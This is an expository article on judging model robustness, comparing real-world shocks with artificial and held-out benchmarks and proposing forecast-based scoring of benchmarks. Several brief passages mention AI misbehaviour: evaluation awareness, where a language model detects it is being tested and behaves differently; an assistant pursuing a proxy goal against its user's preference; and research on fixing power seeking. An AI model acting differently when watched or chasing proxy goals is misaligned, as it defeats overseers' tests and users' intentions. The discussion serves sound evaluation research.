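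When the bias exaggerates the failure, the estimate refutes a claim only if it exceeds the claimed limit by more than the bias and random error together could explain. Suppose a developer claims that an outbreak won't raise a model's error by more than 2 points. The estimate in the hospital example was 6 points with a standard error of about 1.5, so the 95 percent confidence interval starts at about 3. If changes in record-keeping could have added at most half a point, the estimate still refutes the claim. If they could have added 2 points, the true rise might be only 1 point, so the estimate doesn't refute it.

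Whether a single failure refutes a claim depends on how the claim is worded. One well-documented failure refutes "this model never fails in a blackout", even if a researcher picked that blackout because of the failure. Refuting "this model fails in fewer than 1 in 100 blackouts" requires a failure rate from a sample of blackouts that weren't chosen for their outcomes. Developers seldom claim that a model never fails, so one failure usually can't refute their claims.

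The failure also has to concern what the developer claimed was robust. Errors caused by a broken data feed, such as those Leest and colleagues simulated, refute a claim that the whole system is robust, but not a claim that the model learned the right relation between inputs and outcomes.

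## Real shocks compared with benchmarks made by researchers

Developers can test how a model handles change without waiting for a pandemic or a blackout. They can alter or simulate data, train on some places or years and test on others, or withhold all the data from one kind of policy or event. Such tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but they can replace real shocks only if the models that do well on them also do well under real shocks.

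### Altered data and split data

ImageNet-C is the best-known test based on altered data. It takes photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, and adds 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and simulated fog, each at five strengths. The damage doesn't change what a photograph shows, so the original labels still apply. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) applies the same principle to robots, changing the conditions but not the task or the definition of success. Some changes are in place before the robot starts. Others happen while it is working, so they more closely resemble an outage.

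Other benchmarks split existing data without altering it. Koh and colleagues split most of the datasets in *WILDS* by hospital, camera, region or a similar feature, because altered images often don't resemble the changes that occur when models are in use. In one task, a model classifies land use from satellite images taken after its training period. Its accuracy is 55.3 percent in the Americas and 32.8 percent in Africa. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) splits five datasets by date, and *TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) has 15 prediction tasks that use tabular data. In one of these, a model is trained on surveys from most of the United States to predict who votes, then makes predictions for the South.

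*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on three *TableShift* tasks and reported AUROC drops of 0.003 to 0.060. The largest drops came when models predicted lead in children's blood for households at a different level of poverty than those in the training data. Some of the smaller drops could be noise. In the home loan repayment task, the unshifted test covered only 278 borrowers, so its AUROC has a standard error of at least 0.03.

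We can't use *WILDS* scores to estimate how often shifts cause harm, because Koh and colleagues chose shifts that substantially lowered performance. They list others that didn't, including driving images from different places and Yelp reviews from different users and years. Choosing harmful shifts makes sense for a benchmark meant for developing better methods. Splitting data by date also mostly captures gradual change, unless the split happens to fall at an abrupt event.

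### Withholding a policy

Economists have tried to imitate a shock more directly. In *Exploring the Usefulness of a Nonrandom Holdout Sample for Model Validation*, Keane and Wolpin (2007) test a model on people who live under a policy very different from any in its training data. In their 2005 working paper, they count the BART forecast among the earliest tests of a model on a real change, but argue that such opportunities are too rare to wait for.

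Researchers modeled how American women decide about school, work, marriage, children and welfare. They fitted the model to 15 years of data from California, Michigan, New York, North Carolina and Ohio, then used it to predict the decisions of women in Texas, where welfare benefits were much lower. Unlike a before-and-after comparison, this test doesn't assume that nothing else changed between two periods, though Texas may differ from the other states in more than its benefits.

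They compared several models. One assumed that women plan ahead, considering how each choice affects their later wages, benefits and chances of marriage. The others were simpler formulas like those used for BART. All the models fitted the five states well, and simple formulas with a separate constant for each state gave the best predictions for Texas.

Keane and Wolpin then asked what would happen if the five states cut their benefits to Texas's level. The formula with state constants predicted that many more women would go on welfare and have children and that far fewer would work, which makes little sense. Perhaps the constants had absorbed most of the effect of benefit differences between states. Another formula predicted that employment would rise by as much as 20 percentage points, much more than welfare use would fall. The planning model predicted that employment would rise by less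 than 5 points and that welfare use would fall by more.

The model with the best score on withheld data made the worst predictions about changing the policy. However, Keane and Wolpin judged those predictions by economic theory, since no one had observed the five states with Texas's benefit levels. A real benefit cut in those states would have tested the predictions.

### Whether to withhold data at all

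Withholding data has a cost, because the model learns from less of it. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, point out that an ideal Bayesian analyst would never do it. Such an analyst would start with a probability for each candidate model and update it on all the data:

P(model j | data) = P(model j) · p(data | model j) / Σₖ P(model k) · p(data | model k)

The analyst would then average the models' predictions, weighted by these probabilities. A separate test could only waste information.

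The argument fails if modelers can adjust their models after seeing the data. Schorfheide and Wolpin imagine a government that has tried one level of school subsidy and wants to predict the effect of another. It hires two modelers and trusts whichever model fits better. Each modeler has a reason to keep changing the model until it fits, and to report only the final version. The usual penalties for complexity don't prevent this, because they apply only to the final model. In the paper's simulation, the government did best when it withheld half the data and showed the modelers only families who had received the subsidy, or only families who hadn't.

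AI developers face the same temptation with public benchmarks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses AI systems to search for fixes to problems such as hallucination and power seeking, then tests each fix on a benchmark that the search didn't use. That benchmark must involve the same cause of failure in a different domain or in new scenarios, so that memorizing the original cases isn't enough to pass.

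Future shocks have an advantage over withheld data because no one can adjust a model to fit an event that hasn't happened. Someone has to keep withheld data secret, and the data becomes a little less independent each time developers see a score and adjust their model.

### Whether artificial tests predict real robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested whether robustness to altered images carries over to real ones. It evaluated 204 image models under 213 conditions. Some conditions used altered images, while others used unaltered images that differed from the usual test set, such as *ImageNetV2*, a new set of photographs collected by repeating the procedure used to build the original.

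They first had to separate robustness from general ability. A model that scores 90 percent on ordinary photographs and 76 percent on new ones does better on the new ones than a model that scores 80 and 75 percent, but it also loses much more. They therefore defined

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − β(accuracy on ordinary images)

where β is the shifted accuracy that standard models with the same ordinary accuracy usually reach. If standard models that score 90 percent on ordinary photographs usually score 79 percent on the new ones, a model that scores 82 percent there has an effective robustness of 3 points.

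Among models trained with special methods or extra data, effective robustness to damaged images had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on *ImageNetV2*. For images altered to fool a model, the correlation was −0.05. Many methods that worked on altered images hardly helped on new photographs. Training on much more data sometimes helped, but at best it reduced the drop in accuracy on *ImageNetV2* from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

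Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, came to a more favorable conclusion. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. Training on distorted images also reduced a model's error on paintings, toys and other depictions of objects from 63.9 to 53.2 percent. But it did little for a model trained to identify types of shop from North American street photographs. Its error was 27.2 percent on North American photographs and 56.7 percent on French ones, and the best of four training methods lowered the French figure only to 55.4 percent.

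These results are easier to reconcile than the two papers suggest. Artificial blur approximates real blur well, and distorted textures share some features with paintings, but no existing distortion reproduced the differences between American and French storefronts. Taori and colleagues acknowledge the improvement on paintings and other depictions in their later discussion. Their main result concerns averages over many kinds of distortion, and they say that particular kinds may predict particular real shifts.

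A more recent paper, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), supports this reading. It compared how models that label every pixel of a street scene scored on artificially damaged images and on photographs taken in bad weather or at night.

| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
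| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers no longer need to collect such photographs. That conclusion is too strong for fog and night, which matter a great deal for driverless cars. They also correlated raw scores instead of effective robustness, so part of the 0.759 correlation may only reflect that better models tend to score higher on everything.

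Natural-looking test sets can also fail to reveal that a model relies on shortcuts. On most of them, the models that do best on familiar data also do best on shifted data, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happens because the shortcuts models learn still work in the test. If cows stand on grass in both the training and test photographs, a model that recognizes grass will pass. The paper recommends looking for events that break these shortcuts, such as a pandemic. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that averaging over a mixture of examples can create the pattern even if shortcuts hurt performance on some of them. A CoinRun test would have the same problem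 if it had a few coins in new places among thousands at the far right.

### Tests that stop being new

An artificial shift can also become familiar to models as training data changes. ImageNet models were trained on clean photographs, so blur was new to them. Many current models are trained on images from across the web, which include plenty of blur and compression damage. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that high scores on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect familiarity with these corruptions. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, raise the same concern about test sets based on styles such as drawings.

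Li and colleagues responded by inventing six distortions that are very rare online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people, and the best models matched or beat the best people. This is good evidence that those models can handle unfamiliar images. But no camera produces such mosaics, so it is less clear how well the models would handle fog. To find alterations that web-scale training data doesn't already include, researchers may have to make them less and less realistic. An event that happens after a model's training cutoff can be both new to the model and realistic.

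### Masked faces in 2020

When people began wearing masks in 2020, two US agencies tested how well face recognition worked on masked faces. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew digital masks on existing photographs and used more than 6 million images to test how well 89 algorithms could tell whether a masked and an unmasked photograph were of the same person (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020, *Face recognition accuracy with masks using pre-COVID-19 algorithms*). That autumn, at its 2020 Biometric Technology Rally, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had 582 volunteers walk up to cameras with and without their own masks. It paired six camera systems with ten matching algorithms and measured how often each pair identified the right person.

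| Error rate | NIST, drawn masks (%) | DHS, real masks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best, without masks | about 0.3 | about 0 |
| Best, with masks | about 5 | 4 |
| Others, with masks | 20–50 for many algorithms | 23 for the median system |

Masks worsened the best systems' performance by similar amounts in both tests, although the tasks were too different for an exact comparison. Masks added about 16 percentage points to the error rate of DHS's median system, which was already about 7 percent without them.

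The drawn masks let NIST find out which mask features mattered. For example, algorithms made more errors when a mask covered more of the nose. The algorithms it tested also predated the pandemic, so their developers couldn't have prepared them for masks. But a mask drawn on a finished photograph doesn't slip, crease or reflect light, and it can't prevent a camera from finding a face.

DHS's test included these problems, but it was much smaller. If all 582 volunteers used the best system, its 4 percent error rate means about 23 failures, and the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is roughly 2.4 to 5.6 percent. The companies also knew by then that people would be wearing masks, so the test doesn't show how their older systems would have done.

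Neither agency observed ordinary travelers during the pandemic. A record from a working airport could have included people who pulled their masks down when the camera rejected them, and staff who waved them through. Both would have made the system seem more reliable than it was.

### Withheld storms and broken records

Weather forecasting offers a better comparison, because extreme weather keeps happening and instruments record the outcome. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, and many now match or beat physics-based forecasts on average. Their makers want to know whether the models can predict a storm stronger than any in the training data.

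In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained the AI model FourCastNet without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5. The retrained model couldn't accurately forecast category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model had some success with category 5 storms there, so it had apparently learned something from strong storms in other basins.

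*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasts of real record-breaking weather. It compared leading AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with the European weather center's physics-based model on heat, cold and wind more extreme than any in the training years for the same place and season. The physics-based model did better. The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low for record heat and too high for record cold, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the record by a wider margin.

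The two studies support each other. Withholding storms from training isolates the cause, because the retrained model differed from the original only in its training data. But that study tested one AI model in an artificial situation. The study of real record-breaking weather found a similar weakness in several models trained on all the available data. The physics-based model forecast these records better, which shows that the AI models' errors weren't only due to record-breaking weather being hard to predict.

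### Checking a simulator against reality

Simulations can create events that no one has recorded, but their makers have to guess how the world would respond. In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and their Amazon colleagues (2026) checked these guesses by studying two occasions when a major retailer changed how it ordered stock. Their simulator replays real demand, prices and delivery times to calculate what would have happened under different ordering rules.

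The simulator's estimates of the total volume of arriving goods were off by an average of 13.2 percent in one case and 11.8 percent in the other. Its more detailed estimates were less accurate. In the first case, simulated orders explained only 24 percent of the variation in actual orders for individual products, compared with 92 percent for sales.

Even so, a forecasting model did better when trained on the simulator's data for the new ordering rule than when trained on real data from older rules. The simulated data lowered its average error by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points in the first case and by 12.5 to 18.7 points in the second, depending on how far ahead it was forecasting. Wang and colleagues suggest the benefit was larger in the second case because the new rule differed more from the old ones.

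This evidence is about changes the retailer itself made while customers shopped as usual. The simulator uses past demand, so it wouldn't have predicted how shopping changed in 2020.

Some tests described as "sim-to-real" take place entirely in simulation. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained traffic light controllers in one simulator and tested them in a second one that stood in for the real world. This let them change one thing at a time, and they found that delays between a command and the light's response did the most harm. They also tested 18 remedies, some of which made the controller perform worse than it did with no remedy. The study shows that a fix can fail when only one thing has changed, but someone would still have to test the controllers on a street.

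### The methods side by side

| | Altered or simulated data | Real data split by place or time | A withheld policy or event | A real shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | High: researchers choose what changes and how much | Limited to features in the records | Limited to policies and events already in the data | None |
| **Realism** | Good for blur or snow, poor for fog or new habits | Good, but mostly for gradual or regional differences | Good if the withheld cases resemble the future change | Complete for that event |
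| **Known truth** | Nearly always | Usually | Yes for what happened, no for policies never tried | Often late or incomplete |
| **Repeatability** | Exact | Exact | Exact, but less independent with each use | None, except in a replay |
| **Leakage into training** | Likely once the alteration is common or public | Likely for models trained on web data | Low if researchers control the training data | Low if the event follows the cutoff |
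| **Statistical power** | Very high | Many records, sometimes few places | Many records, often one policy | Low: often a single event |
| **Cost of failure** | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none | Patients, passengers or customers bear it |
| **Separating goals** | Best: researchers can make the goals disagree | Poor if the shortcut still works | Good if the withheld cases are ones where the goals disagree | Good when the goals happen to disagree |

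Artificial tests are better when researchers already suspect a particular weakness, because researchers can vary one feature and repeat the test thousands of times. They are also the only acceptable option when a failure could kill someone. Their main limitation is that they only cover changes someone has thought of. Another problem with testing language models this way is evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested and may behave differently.

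Real shocks are most useful for discovering changes that no one thought to simulate, such as cancer patients missing their blood tests. A single shock is rarely enough to compare two similar models.

### Using shocks to score benchmarks

A benchmark score matters mostly as a prediction of how a model will do outside the benchmark. Researchers can therefore record scores as forecasts and judge the benchmark by how well those scores predict the model's performance during later shocks.

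Suppose a robotaxi company has two frozen driving models, A and B, and A does better in a simulated blackout. The researchers turn this result into a forecast, such as a 70 percent chance that A will need less help than B per dark traffic signal in the next real blackout. They register the forecast and a trigger that defines which blackouts count. They also register a baseline forecast that uses only the models' records on ordinary days, because a benchmark that only identifies the generally better model adds nothing. If those records are equally good, the baseline is 50 percent. The company then runs A on a random half of its cars and B on the rest, so that the same blackout tests both models.

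After each blackout, the researchers calculate

benchmark's gain = ln(probability the benchmark gave to the outcome) − ln(probability the baseline gave to it)

The gain is ln(0.7 / 0.5) = 0.34 if A does better and ln(0.3 / 0.5) = −0.51 if B does better. Schorfheide and Wolpin use the same logarithmic rule to reward their modelers because it gives them the highest expected score when they report the probabilities they believe. A modeler who believes that A has a 70 percent chance expects a score of −0.61 for reporting 70 percent and −0.76 for exaggerating to 90 percent.

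One blackout provides little evidence about the benchmark. If the benchmark's 70 percent forecasts are exactly right, the average gain is 0.08 per blackout, with a standard deviation of 0.39. About 90 independent blackouts would be needed for the average to be two standard errors above zero. If the benchmark could make 90 percent forecasts that were also right, 13 blackouts would be enough. Adding cars would hardly help, so the procedure suits events that recur often, such as storms and power cuts, but would take centuries for pandemics.

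Researchers can learn more from each event by forecasting how much each model's error will rise, instead of only which model will do better. They should also record the resulting level of error because, as *ControlledShifts* (2026) points out, a weak model may get only slightly worse if its error was already high. A reference model also helps here by showing how much of the rise came from harder cases. A benchmark shouldn't be marked down for missing a rise that came entirely from harder cases, unless it was presented as a predictor of the total rise.

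Researchers can also name a proxy goal in the forecast. If Alice's scheduling assistant keeps booking restaurants in a simulation where she prefers video calls, they can predict that it will keep booking them during a real lockdown. They can also state what they would expect from an assistant that was merely confused, such as bookings with no consistent pattern. The lockdown then tests the hypothesis about the goal that they formed from the simulation.

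When a benchmark wrongly predicts how a model will handle a real shock, the shock may show what the benchmark lacks. A simulated blackout with only one car would have missed the queue for remote assistance that stranded Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout. Waymo could add the queue to its simulation and replay the blackout, but developers could then tune their models to the replay, so testing the revised benchmark would require a new blackout.
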